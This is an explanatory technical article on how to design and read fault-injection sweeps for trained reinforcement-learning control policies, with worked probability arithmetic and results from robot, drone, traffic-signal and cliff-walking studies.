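# Testing trained reinforcement-learning agents under injected failures: how to design and read failure-probability sweeps

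## What a failure-probability sweep is

A failure-probability sweep tests how a trained control policy behaves when its sensors, motors or surroundings go wrong. The experimenter takes a policy trained without faults, injects faults at a series of increasing rates, and records at each rate how often the policy succeeds, how often it crashes and how long it lasts. The experimenter then plots success against the fault rate, usually to see whether success declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

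Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to a success, a crash or the time limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Nominal performance is performance with no injected fault.

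### Where a fault can enter

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software interface for simulated tasks. A reset command puts the environment in a starting state and returns a first observation. The policy picks an action, and a step command carries it out, moves the environment to its next state, and returns a new observation and a reward. This repeats until the episode ends.

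*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing policies under disturbance, allows faults at three places in this loop. An observation fault alters what the policy receives from the environment, so the policy acts on a false picture of the state. An action fault makes the body execute a different action from the one the policy chose. An environment fault changes the rule that produces the next state, for example through stronger gravity, more wind or a longer leg. The benchmark also allows false rewards, but these matter only while an agent is still learning, because a finished policy that takes only observations as input acts the same whatever the reward.

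Where a fault is injected affects the information available to the policy. An action fault leaves the observations accurate, and they contain evidence that the body did not execute the command. With an observation fault, the body executes commands correctly but the observations are wrong.

This kind of sweep is a zero-shot test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this as evaluating a policy on versions of an environment that differ from the training ones, without any further training on those versions or data from them. In a fault test, the policy meets a fault that was absent from training and its weights stay fixed, though a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode. Gu and colleagues call this arrangement "post-training" disruption, as opposed to "in-training" disruption, where the disturbance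 is also present during learning.

Authors also use the word "zero-shot" for other things. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for moving a policy from simulation to a real robot hand, although the policy had trained on the same kinds of fault it then met. *CAPABLE* (2026) adds a learned correction to a pretrained robot model of a type that usually learns by imitation. It defines an "unseen actuator" as a joint whose failure is missing from all stages of training, but failures of other joints may well have been present. It is worth checking what each policy had not met before.

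A fault is a defect that the experimenter injects, while a crash is an outcome in which the agent falls, collides or otherwise ends the attempt unsafely. An episode can contain dozens of faults without a crash, or a crash without any faults. Researchers blur this distinction by using "failure" for both.

### Kinds of fault

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FailBench, a simulation framework for household robots with the longest recent catalogue of faults. It lists 19 types, which the authors call failures, grouped under actuators, sensors, grippers and power supply. Eight have an instant onset, taking full effect on injection, and eleven have a gradual onset, developing or persisting over time. The authors name only five types as working in the injector so far. The table below matches the faults that recur in published sweeps with the nearest FailBench entry.

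| Fault | What the injection does | Where it enters | Nearest FailBench entry | Onset there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Repeats the reading from the moment the fault began | Observation | None | – |
| Dropped reading | Puts a blank, often zeros, in place of the reading | Observation | Sensor dropout | Instant |
| Drift | Adds an error that grows | Observation | Bias drift | Gradual |
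| Delay | Supplies an old reading or an old command | Observation or action | Control delay | Gradual |
| Weakened motor | Delivers a fraction of the command | Action | Partial degradation | Gradual |
| Locked joint | Holds the joint where it was | Action or environment | Stuck position | Instant |
| Changed dynamics | Alters mass, damping or friction | Environment | Increased friction | Gradual |

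The missing row for frozen readings matters because frozen and dropped readings can have very different effects. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two robot-arm models that learned by imitation. The models succeeded in 28.9% and 51.6% of episodes when the scene camera was blacked out, but each succeeded in less than 10% when it was frozen. A frozen image looks valid, unlike a black one, and becomes more misleading as the arm moves.

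The meaning of a sweep's results depends heavily on how the experimenter writes the fault into the simulator. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), which trains robot-arm policies partly by imitation, multiplies each observation by a variable that is redrawn as 1 or 0 at every step, so a dropped observation becomes a row of zeros. The probability it reports is the chance that the observation arrives, so the fault probability is one minus that value. Zeros can also represent a valid reading. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) encodes a laser range scan so that zero means free space, and replacing that scan with zeros would give the policy the same input as an open path.

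For motors, *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) uses one formula for three faults: applied thrust = s × commanded thrust + d. A weakened thruster has s between 0 and 1 and d = 0. A dead one has s = 0 and d = 0, and one stuck open has s = 1 and a positive d, which adds thrust regardless of the policy's command. Locked joints are simulated in two ways. Deng and colleagues freeze the joint's command, which leaves the joint free to give way under load, while FailBench changes joint constraints and motor strength inside the physics simulation.

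Besides its type, a fault has a probability (how often it starts or acts), a severity (how strong it is once present), a duration and an onset time. A sweep normally varies one of these and holds the others constant, so the curve shows the effect of that one property. Gu and colleagues ran two series of tests on a simulated four-legged robot. The first was a severity sweep that disturbed the robot's actions every 50 steps at three different strengths. The second tested frequency by keeping the strength constant and changing the interval from 50 steps to 100. Reward fell with both stronger and more frequent disturbances.

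When a fault starts can affect results as much as how severe it is. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi cut all vision from a simulated ground robot, trained by imitating a planner, at 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds into episodes of at most 12 seconds. Success rates were 65.2%, 72.4%, 83.6% and 87.6%, respectively. Part of that rise is due to episode length. Judging by their energy figures, the average episode with full vision lasted about 330 steps, or 6.6 seconds, so many robots had probably arrived, or nearly arrived, before the latest blackout began. Deng and colleagues deal with this problem by discarding and rerunning any episode that ends before its fault starts, and by scoring the ten seconds after onset.

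### Why the unit of probability matters

A fault probability means little without its unit. Suppose that a fault strikes each step with chance p, independently of the other steps. One step passes without a fault with probability 1 − p, and T steps in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^T. An episode of T steps therefore contains at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)^T

For an episode of 250 steps this rises very fast:

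| Fault probability per step | Episodes with at least one fault | Average faulty steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 12.5 |

Many grids are too coarse to show the rise. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a study of simulated control tasks, used the levels 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for stuck and dropped sensors. If these are per-step probabilities and an episode lasts 250 steps, the first level above zero already affects 92% of episodes, and every later level affects practically all of them. Such a grid can show what happens as faults become more frequent within an episode, but not what one rare fault does.

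Solving the formula for p gives p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/T), the failure probability that exposes a share q of episodes. For 250-step episodes, exposing 10%, 50% and 90% of them requires p of about 0.0004, 0.0028 and 0.0092, all below the first non-zero level of the 2020 grid.

The chance of at least one fault rises with episode length. At p = 0.001, it would be 45% for a 600-step episode, the maximum in Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's test. *ScanDreamer* (2026), a study of drone navigation without injected faults, allows flights of up to 150 seconds at 20 steps a second. Over those 3,000 steps, the chance would be 95% at the same p. The chance also rises with the number of sensors. A simulated walker in the 2020 study has 18 observation values. If each could fail independently with p = 0.001 per step, the exponent would be 18 × 250, and 99% of episodes would contain at least one fault. Faults that persist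 over several steps don't change this chance, but they increase the number of faulty steps.

If a policy always fails at its first fault, its success rate still declines smoothly as the failure probability p rises. Its success rate is its nominal rate times (1 − p)^T, which over 250 steps leaves 78% of nominal success at p = 0.001, 61% at 0.002, 29% at 0.005 and 8% at 0.01. A gentle slope at low probabilities is therefore weak evidence of fault tolerance unless the curve lies clearly above this baseline.

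Other studies set the probability per episode. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trains one of its comparison policies with a fault in 80% of episodes, drawn at the start of the episode and lasting throughout. A probability of 0.8 per step would be a different experiment. A study can also use a per-step probability within the episodes that have a fault. Deng and colleagues inject a fault in half of all training episodes, and if that fault is intermittent command loss, each command to the affected joint is lost with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. This second probability is effectively a measure of severity, because it sets how bad the fault is once it has begun.

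The same arithmetic surprises people outside robotics. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) calculates that if each software test has a 2% chance of failing, 45.5% of runs with 30 tests will have at least one failure.

### How an episode can end

Most goal-directed tasks end in success, a crash or a timeout. Towers and colleagues call the ending termination if it depends on the state the agent has reached, as success and crashes do, and truncation if time ran out. In a balancing task, though, staying up until the time limit is success.

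Success and crash rates need not add up to one, because some episodes time out. *ScanDreamer* reports 1,560 test episodes of NavRL, a previously released drone policy. The drone reached the goal in 33.8% of them, collided in 11.3%, and ran out of time in 54.5%, mostly while looping over ground it had already covered. The few remaining flights left the permitted altitude band. Counting all the unsuccessful flights (66%) as crashes would overstate the collision rate nearly sixfold. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), another navigation study without injected faults, removing one part of the training method raised the crash rate only from 0.08 to 0.10, while success dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

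Faults can act almost entirely on this third category. Deng and colleagues took a policy that had learned to rotate a cube in a simulated robot hand without joint faults, and tested it on a mixture of six fault types. They scored each episode as a success, a drop, or a failure without a drop. Success fell from 97.5% to 87.7%. Drops, the nearest thing to a crash in this task, also fell slightly, from 1.9% to 1.6%, so counting only drops would have missed the damage. Episodes where the hand kept hold of the cube but failed to turn it properly rose from 0.7% to 10.7%.

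Success and crash rates can add up to less than one, or to more than one if contact counts as a crash without ending the episode. In real-robot trials by Suh and colleagues with a blacked-out scene camera, nine of ten attempts succeeded, but in two of those nine the arm touched something it should not have. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi count collisions per episode without ending the episode on contact, and warn that a robot can avoid contact by stalling. On unfamiliar wall and floor textures, one of their networks never reached the goal and averaged 4.9 collisions, while another succeeded 58.4% of the time and averaged 11.4.

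### Running the sweep

In outline, a sweep takes five steps.

1. Fix the policies. No learning happens during the test, and the rule for choosing actions stays the same at every level. If a policy produces a range of possible actions, the experimenter decides beforehand whether to take the average or draw at random. Several policies from separate training runs are better than one, for reasons of sample size.

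2. Choose the fault and its levels. This means stating the type, the place of entry and the unit of probability, and holding severity, duration and onset to a known rule. The levels should include zero and, for faults per step, some values low enough to leave many episodes untouched.

3. Run the episodes, reusing the same starting conditions at every level where possible. Deng and colleagues balance their test so that every combination of six fault types, 16 joints and three severities appears 48 times, which makes 13,824 episodes. Their fault-free episodes get a pretend onset time, so that the nominal score also covers a ten-second window.

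4. Log the fault that actually occurred. *Alpha* (2026), a test of a robot arm under the control of a large language model, requested camera delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.50 seconds. The stored history was too short to supply them, and all three settings delivered equally stale images. Plotted against the requested delay, the result would be a flat line that looks like robustness.

5. Record the ending of every episode and the time at which it came. An episode that ends before any crash is censored: its time to failure is known only to be longer than the time observed, and the analysis of time to failure has to allow for that.

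## Stuck and dropped sensors in simulated robots and traffic signals

Describing a persistent fault requires at least two numbers: how often it starts and how long it lasts. Neither alone predicts the damage. Two older studies varied both, one with simulated robots and the other with a traffic light.

### Probability and duration on simulated robots

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* introduced the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control tasks with optional hardware problems. The researchers used four tasks. In one, a cart swings up a pole, and the policy receives 5 observation values. In the other three, a two-legged walker (18 values), a four-legged robot (78) and a humanoid (67) have to walk.

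The suite applies faults to each value separately. A stuck value freezes and a dropped value becomes zero, and either fault lasts for a set number of steps. The researchers varied both the fault probability and this duration, which ranged from 0 to 50 steps. They trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five seeds, and scored each by its average return over the last 100 episodes of training.

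The faults were present throughout that training, so these curves show how well an algorithm can learn to control a robot with unreliable sensors, not how well it handles faults zero-shot. A low score could mean that the faults slowed learning rather than made the task impossible.

Both kinds of fault substantially reduced final performance, though the algorithms stayed close to their best return at the mildest setting, a probability of 0.01 and a duration of one step. But when the researchers combined that setting with mild delays, noise and several other problems, D4PG's return fell from 983 to 514 on the walker and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. Sweeps that inject one fault at a time can't reveal such combined effects.

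At low levels of failure, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones. This is plausible because a joint moves little in a few steps, so its last reading is still nearly right, while the zero from a dropped sensor may be far off. Cameras can show the same pattern when failures are short, as *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) found with robot-arm policies of a type that usually learns by imitation, but a long freeze can be worse than a blackout.

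The suite's grid of probabilities and durations also contains a comparison that its published discussion leaves out. Suppose that p is a probability per step and that a new fault can start only on a working sensor. The sensor then works for (1 − p)/p steps on average before each fault of N steps, so it is faulty for a share N / (N + (1 − p)/p) of the time. Four very different settings give a share of about one third:

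| Fault probability | Duration in steps | Share of time each value is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 34% |

Comparing these four would separate the effect of longer faults from the effect of more total time under fault. Raising the duration at a fixed probability increases both the length of each fault and the total time under fault.

Comparisons between the tasks partly reflect how many values can fail in each. With a failure probability of 0.01 and a duration of one step, 95% of the cart-pole's observations have no faults, compared with only 46% of the four-legged robot's.

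The study's zero-shot test changed the simulated bodies rather than their sensors. The researchers took D4PG policies trained without any of these problems and changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole, the walker's thigh length or the friction of its feet. In many cases the policy failed completely. When they instead varied such properties from episode to episode during training, a wider range mainly slowed learning. Good results from training with this variation are little evidence that a policy trained without it would cope with the same changes.

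### A sensor that fails and recovers

The suite's faults last a fixed number of steps, but Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used random durations. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability a, and a failed one recovers with probability b. Network engineers use the same two-state process, often called the Gilbert–Elliott model, to model bursts of lost messages.

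Let f be the long-run share of time that a sensor spends in the failed state. At an average step, the chance that it is working and then fails is (1 − f)a, and the chance that it is failed and then recovers is fb. In the long run these must balance, so (1 − f)a = fb, which gives

f = a / (a + b)

An outage lasts exactly k steps if the sensor stays failed k − 1 times and then recovers. This has probability (1 − b)^(k−1) × b, so the average outage lasts 1/b steps. By the same reasoning, the average working spell lasts 1/a steps.

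Rodrigues and Azevedo chose two settings with the same share of failed time. With a = 1% and b = 5%, the failed share is 0.01/0.06, or 16.7%, and the mean outage is 20 steps. With a = 0.1% and b = 0.5%, the failed share is the same, but the mean outage is 200 steps.

The probability of entering the failed state, a, is easy to mistake for the long-run share of failures. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used its configured loss rate of 1% as a. With a recovery probability of 35%, the expected long-run loss was 2.78%.

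The formula for f also assumes a long episode. If every sensor starts out working, failures take time to build up. In a 250-step episode, sensors would be failed about 16% of the time in the 20-step setting but only about 8% in the 200-step setting, so comparing the two would no longer be fair.

### How the traffic controllers fared

The controller in this study ran a single four-way junction in simulation. Every ten seconds it chose which of four signal phases (groups of traffic movements) would get a green light. For each phase, it observed the longest queue in any lane and the time since the last green. A failed sensor reported a queue of zero, the same reading as an empty lane.

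Rodrigues and Azevedo injected faults into either a single lane's sensor or the reading for a whole phase. A fault in one lane's sensor often changes nothing, because the controller uses only the longest queue in the phase. A fault in the phase reading hides all of the phase's lanes. They also trained controllers with and without "dropout", which randomly switches off units of the neural network during training and is unrelated to dropped sensors. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of travel time, in seconds, over ten runs.

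| Faulty reading | Network dropout | 20-step outages | 200-step outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | No | 314.5 ± 13.1 | 258.6 ± 18.2 |
| Single lane | Yes | 222.3 ± 3.0 | 233.4 ± 7.5 |
| Whole phase | No | 355.0 ± 18.2 | 436.8 ± 52.5 |
| Whole phase | Yes | 286.3 ± 13.7 | 280.8 ± 31.0 |

Without sensor faults, travel time was 202.0 seconds under the learned controller, 300.4 under a conventional controller that responds to traffic, and 341.1 under a fixed timetable. When its sensors were faulty, the learned controller with network dropout still beat both fault-free alternatives in all four conditions, but without network dropout it beat the conventional controller in only one.

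These controllers had trained with sensor failures, so the results in the table are not zero-shot either. In a separate comparison under 20-step outages, a controller that had trained without failures was very unreliable and sometimes performed extremely badly. Rodrigues and Azevedo concluded that controllers need to encounter failures in training.

Later evidence suggests that advice is less general. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested traffic controllers on ten simulated road networks. Each lane detector failed with a probability of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, drawn once per episode, and a failed detector read zero until the episode ended. Of the three sensing problems tested, these failures had the smallest median effect on controllers trained without them. The countermeasures, which included training on a mixture of sensing faults, often made performance under these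 failures worse. However, every result comes from one training seed. The training mixture also contained noise and shorter detection ranges, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures alone.

Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, found similarly mixed results for learned position estimators that feed a conventional robot controller. Training on longer sensor outages cut one estimator's path error from 1.72 to 1.06 metres when several sensing problems occurred together, but did not help consistently when the outage was the only problem.

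### Why equal failed time can do unequal harm

In the 2019 table, lengthening outages from 20 to 200 steps raised the average travel time in two rows and lowered it in the other two. The standard deviation rose in all four, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9.

The wider spread is to be expected from the fault process. If one step is one ten-second decision, a four-hour episode has 1,440 steps. Each sensor then has about 12 outages per episode with the short setting, so their effects average out, but only about one with the long setting. With the long setting, a given sensor works without interruption in 24% of episodes, while one outage in six lasts more than an hour.

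The change in the average depends on how harm builds up during an outage. Suppose a phase with a failed reading gets no green light and its queue grows steadily. The queue's length is then proportional to the time since the outage began, and the total waiting time is proportional to the square of the outage's length. One outage of 200 steps therefore causes ten times as much waiting as ten outages of 20 steps. A real controller may do better, because it still observes how long each phase has gone without a green light.

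Short outages can also be more harmful than long ones. If a robot falls over whenever a sensor fails, the number of falls depends on how many episodes contain a fault, not on how long each outage lasts. Over 250 steps, a failure rate of 1% per step would then cause over four times as many falls as a rate of 0.1%, even if the sensor spent the same share of time failed in the long run.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of duration more cleanly, although it uses temporary overrides instead of sensor faults. Another controller steered a simulated drone for a fixed number of steps before handing control back to the policy. The study ran each episode with and without the interruptions from the same starting conditions, and counted the pairs in which only the interrupted flight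 failed. The length of the longest interruption was a better guide to the harm than the total length. With 20 interrupted steps in total, only the interrupted flight failed in about 30% of pairs for four interruptions of 5 steps, 37% for two of 10 steps, and 48% for one of 20 steps. Three interruptions of 10 steps, or 30 in total, gave only about 35%.

Conrad and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's memory, which drifts while another controller is flying. Short breaks give it a chance to recover. How well a protection against faults works can also depend on how long the faults last. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a test of cooperating agents that lose 40% of their messages, sending duplicates raised task completion from 55.0% to 86.1% when losses were independent. When losses came in bursts, which tend to destroy both copies, completion rose only from 58.3% to 68.3%.

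### Memory and randomly missing observations

A policy with memory can use earlier observations to fill in missing ones. Noronha and Liang's MEMBOT does this with a recurrent network that estimates the current state from past observations, and the policy acts on that estimate. They trained the system first to imitate scripted demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning and some continued imitation.

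The MEMBOT paper tests its method on three simulated robot-arm tasks with a 50-step limit, using three training seeds and 100 episodes per seed. Each drop removed the whole observation and occurred independently of earlier steps. The table compares the success rates of MEMBOT's state-space version, which uses a simple recurrent network, and a policy without memory.

| Task and policy | 0% dropped | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
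|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate-slide, MEMBOT | 95% | 84% | 70% | 41% | 9% |
| Plate-slide, no memory | 46% | 44% | 31% | 18% | 1% |
| Handle-press, MEMBOT | 82% | 75% | 76% | 54% | 7% |
| Handle-press, no memory | 39% | 36% | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Drawer-close, MEMBOT | 54% | 56% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Drawer-close, no memory | 64% | 56% | 51% | 48% | 37% |

Noronha and Liang write that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half of the observations are missing. MEMBOT did better than that on the drawer-close task but lost over 90% of its nominal success on the other two tasks.

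How much memory helps also depends on the task. On plate-slide, MEMBOT was twice as successful as the policy without memory when there were no faults. With 25% of observations dropped, MEMBOT kept 43% of its nominal success and the policy without memory kept 39%, so their fault tolerance was nearly the same. On handle-press, the figures were 66% and 44%, a clearer benefit. All of these numbers are somewhat doubtful, because the paper's text describes the two policies as roughly equal with full observation.

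This experiment does not test long outages. Independent dropping is the special case of the two-state process where a + b = 1, so a sensor's chance of failing at the next step is the same whether or not it has just failed. Even with half of the observations missing, the average outage is 2 steps, and only 6% of outages last 5 steps or longer. Isolated gaps are easy to handle without memory. With 5% of observations dropped, 92% of 50-step episodes have at least one missing observation, yet the policy without memory kept 96% of its nominal success on plate-slide.

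It is also unclear whether the test was zero-shot. Noronha and Liang describe hiding observations at varying rates during training but list training with different rates as future work.

### Designing and reporting a sweep over persistent faults

An experimenter can choose the failed share f and the mean outage length B first, then calculate the two probabilities as b = 1/B and a = fb/(1 − f). The experimenter can then vary f or B while holding the other constant.

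| Mean outage | b | a for 5% failed time | a for 20% failed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0.0125 |
| 200 steps | 0.005 | 0.00026 | 0.00125 |

The failed time changes along a row and the outage length changes down a column, with the other held fixed. Field records can help choose the range. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% never reported data and the rest were missing 29% of their measurements on average. A sweep for such detectors would need to include both permanent and temporary failures.

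A sweep report should give the probability that a fault starts, with its unit, and the distribution of durations, because a fixed 20 steps and a random duration with a mean of 20 are different tests. It should also give the failed share observed in the episodes and the longest outage in each. The failed share depends on whether sensors start in working order. Starting each sensor in the failed state with probability f removes the slow build-up of failures, but a sensor that starts frozen has no earlier reading to repeat.

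Readers also need to know what value a failed sensor reports, whether the policy trained with such faults, and how many sensors can fail and whether they fail together. If the walker's 18 observation values each fail independently in 16.7% of steps, all of them work in only 4% of steps. If they all fail together, as in MEMBOT, the policy gets a complete observation in 83% of steps and nothing in the rest.

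## Randomly replaced actions in cliff walking and an inverted pendulum

A policy with perfect observations can still fail if its chosen actions are not carried out. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a simple fault of this kind, in which the simulator has probability p of replacing the policy's chosen action at every step.

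### The test

The test used two tasks. In cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. In the inverted pendulum, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright.

The replacement action was either random or adversarial. A random replacement was equally likely to be any available action. The adversarial replacement was always a step down in cliff walking and a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart. Both kinds do less harm than the replacement probability p suggests. A random replacement can match the policy's own choice, so with four possible moves, p = 0.2 changes only 15% of actions. A push to the left helps if the pole is already leaning left.

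Liu and colleagues compared ORLC, a non-robust algorithm, with their own algorithm, ARRLC. They trained both in a simulator that did not replace actions. ARRLC optimizes for the case where an adversary takes over with probability ρ, which they set to 0.2. This training parameter is separate from p, the fault probability in the test.

Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and rewards were averaged over 100 episodes per setting. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than ORLC when the simulator replaced actions. The results are published only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In the pendulum task, the return is effectively a time to failure, and an episode that reaches 100 is censored.

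### Two routes past the cliff

Expecting faults changes the best route, as a short calculation shows. According to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

The shortest route goes up one cell, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves. At 11 of these, one of the four possible actions causes a fall. From the start that action is a step right, and from the ten cells above the cliff it is a step down. Ignoring detours, the chance of a first crossing without a fall under random replacement is

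(1 − p/4)^11

A route one row further from the cliff takes 15 moves. One bad replacement at the start can still cause a fall, but elsewhere a fall takes two in a row. At 12 points on the route, one replacement can put the agent next to the cliff, so the chance of no fall is about (1 − p/4) × (1 − (p/4)²)^12.

The adversary that always steps down can't make the agent fall from the start cell. The agent's probability of avoiding a fall is (1 − p)^10 on the path along the edge and about (1 − p²)^10 on the path one row up.

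| Chance of no fall on first crossing | Random, p = 0.1 | Random, p = 0.2 | Step down, p = 0.1 | Step down, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 76% | 57% | 35% | 11% |
| One row further away | 97% | 92% | 90% | 66% |

Detours make an agent pass some dangerous cells more than once, which lowers these figures by up to about six percentage points.

The longer route takes only 2 extra moves and avoids ten chances of a 100-point loss, so under random replacement it becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 0.8%. Training a policy to maximise reward without faults favours the shorter route.

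How the task handles falls strongly affects the outcome measure. An agent that starts again after each fall, and crosses without falling with probability S, falls (1 − S)/S times on average before reaching the goal. Along the edge, it averages 0.32 falls at p = 0.1 and 0.76 at p = 0.2, which gives average returns of roughly −47 and −93, compared with −18 and −24 for the longer route. But nearly every agent on either route would reach the goal within 100 steps, so a plot of success rates would be almost flat. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a similar grid task, moving into a hole ends the episode. If falling off the cliff also ended the episode, the success rate along the edge would drop to 57% at p = 0.2.

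Return can also be misleading. An agent that avoids the cliff for 100 steps but never reaches the goal scores −100, which is better than the −113 scored by an agent that falls on its first move and then takes the shortest route to the goal. Average returns are also noisy when a rare event carries such a large penalty. For the edge route at p = 0.2, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 12 points. Recording falls and arrivals separately is better.

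### A reference curve for independent damage

The formula for the edge route is a special case of a more general curve. Suppose that a fault strikes each step with probability p, and that each fault is fatal with probability q, whatever happened before. A given step is then fatal with probability pq, and the chance of surviving T steps is

(1 − pq)^T

With q = 0.1 and T = 250, survival is 78% at p = 0.01 and 29% at p = 0.05. Setting q = 1 gives the earlier first-fault baseline, (1 − p)^T. For the edge route, q is 1/4, and T is 11 because only 11 of its moves are dangerous.

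The formula also works in reverse. If S is survival under faults divided by nominal survival, then

q = (1 − S^(1/T)) / p

A policy that survives half of its 100-step episodes at p = 0.2 has a q of about 3.5%, so it withstands most replaced actions. This q value is more informative than the survival rate alone because it accounts for the number of faults and the length of the episode.

Calculating q at each fault level also tests the assumption that faults do damage independently. If they do, q should be the same at every level, apart from chance variation. If q rises with p, faults do more damage when they come close together. This happens on the longer cliff route because, away from the start, the agent can fall only if two actions in a row are replaced.

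### Why the pendulum can depart from the curve

After a replaced action pushes the pole the wrong way, the policy needs several steps to bring it back upright. A second wrong push during that time can tip the already tilted pole further, so the damage from a fault depends on how recently the last one occurred.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that a single replaced action is always harmless, but a second one within the next five steps always makes the pole fall. The table compares this model with independent damage over 250 steps, with q set to 4.6% so that the two agree at p = 0.01.

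| Fault probability per step | Survival, independent damage | Survival, compounding damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.02 | 79% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 10% |

At low fault probabilities, the number of single faults grows with p, while the number of close pairs of faults grows roughly with p². Results at p = 0.01 alone could not distinguish these two policies, and extrapolating from those results to p = 0.05 with the independent curve would badly overestimate survival.

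Real pendulums are less clear-cut than this model. Pushes in random directions partly cancel out, while those from an adversary that always pushes left add up, so faults should compound more with the adversary if the pushes are equally large. Compounding also depends on how quickly the policy recovers, since a faster recovery leaves less time for a second fault to occur.

A sweep can test whether faults compound by comparing isolated faults with pairs of faults a few steps apart, while keeping the total number of faults constant. If the pairs cause more falls, the curve that assumes faults act independently does not apply.

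### Training for a fault that the simulator never injects

The model behind ARRLC comes from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, who call it the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. In the robust version, the action that the body carries out comes from a mixture of two policies:

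executed policy = (1 − ρ) × agent's policy + ρ × adversary's policy

The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the worst possible adversary. For a task with a fixed number of steps, Liu and colleagues show how to calculate this policy backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is then

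V(s) = (1 − ρ) × max Q(s, a) + ρ × min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions. Suppose that the best action at the cliff edge is worth −10 and the worst, a fall, is worth −110. An ordinary algorithm values that cell at −10. With ρ = 0.2, the value becomes 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−110) = −30, so a longer route away from the edge looks better.

Liu and colleagues prove that at least one optimal robust policy is deterministic, meaning it picks a single action in each state. They also show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the amount of data ARRLC needs grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning.

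*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) puts the same weighted value into standard learning algorithms, so none of this requires a simulator that replaces actions. An agent has to know roughly how bad each action is, which it can learn by trying actions itself, without experiencing an attack.

Klima and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then ran 50,000 test episodes with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. In cliff walking, the robust algorithms did about as well as the best ordinary ones, which they attribute to the small number of safe routes. The robust algorithms did clearly better in a larger grid with puddles to avoid. One of them moved further from the puddles even with an assumed attack probability of only 0.001, because an equally short but safer path was available.

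In that comparison, the assumed and actual attack probabilities were equal. Klima and colleagues also fixed the assumed probability at 0.1 and varied the actual one. The robust algorithms still beat the ordinary ones in most cases, so a rough estimate of the fault probability can be good enough.

Whether such a policy is zero-shot depends on what counts as training on a fault. The answer can differ for the data and for the learning rule:

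| Algorithm | Adversarial actions deliberately added to training data | Learning rule assumes an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| ORLC | No | No |
| Klima and colleagues' robust algorithms | No | Yes |
| ARRLC | Yes | Yes |

ARRLC belongs in the last row because, although its simulator never replaces an action, the algorithm chooses the action it estimates to be worst with probability ρ. Its policy, unlike ORLC's, is therefore not zero-shot for this type of fault. Klima and colleagues' policies are zero-shot in the sense that their training data contained no attacks, but their designers built in the expectation of the fault. Comparing ORLC with ARRLC shows the benefit of preparing for a fault, not of a better algorithm for unexpected ones.

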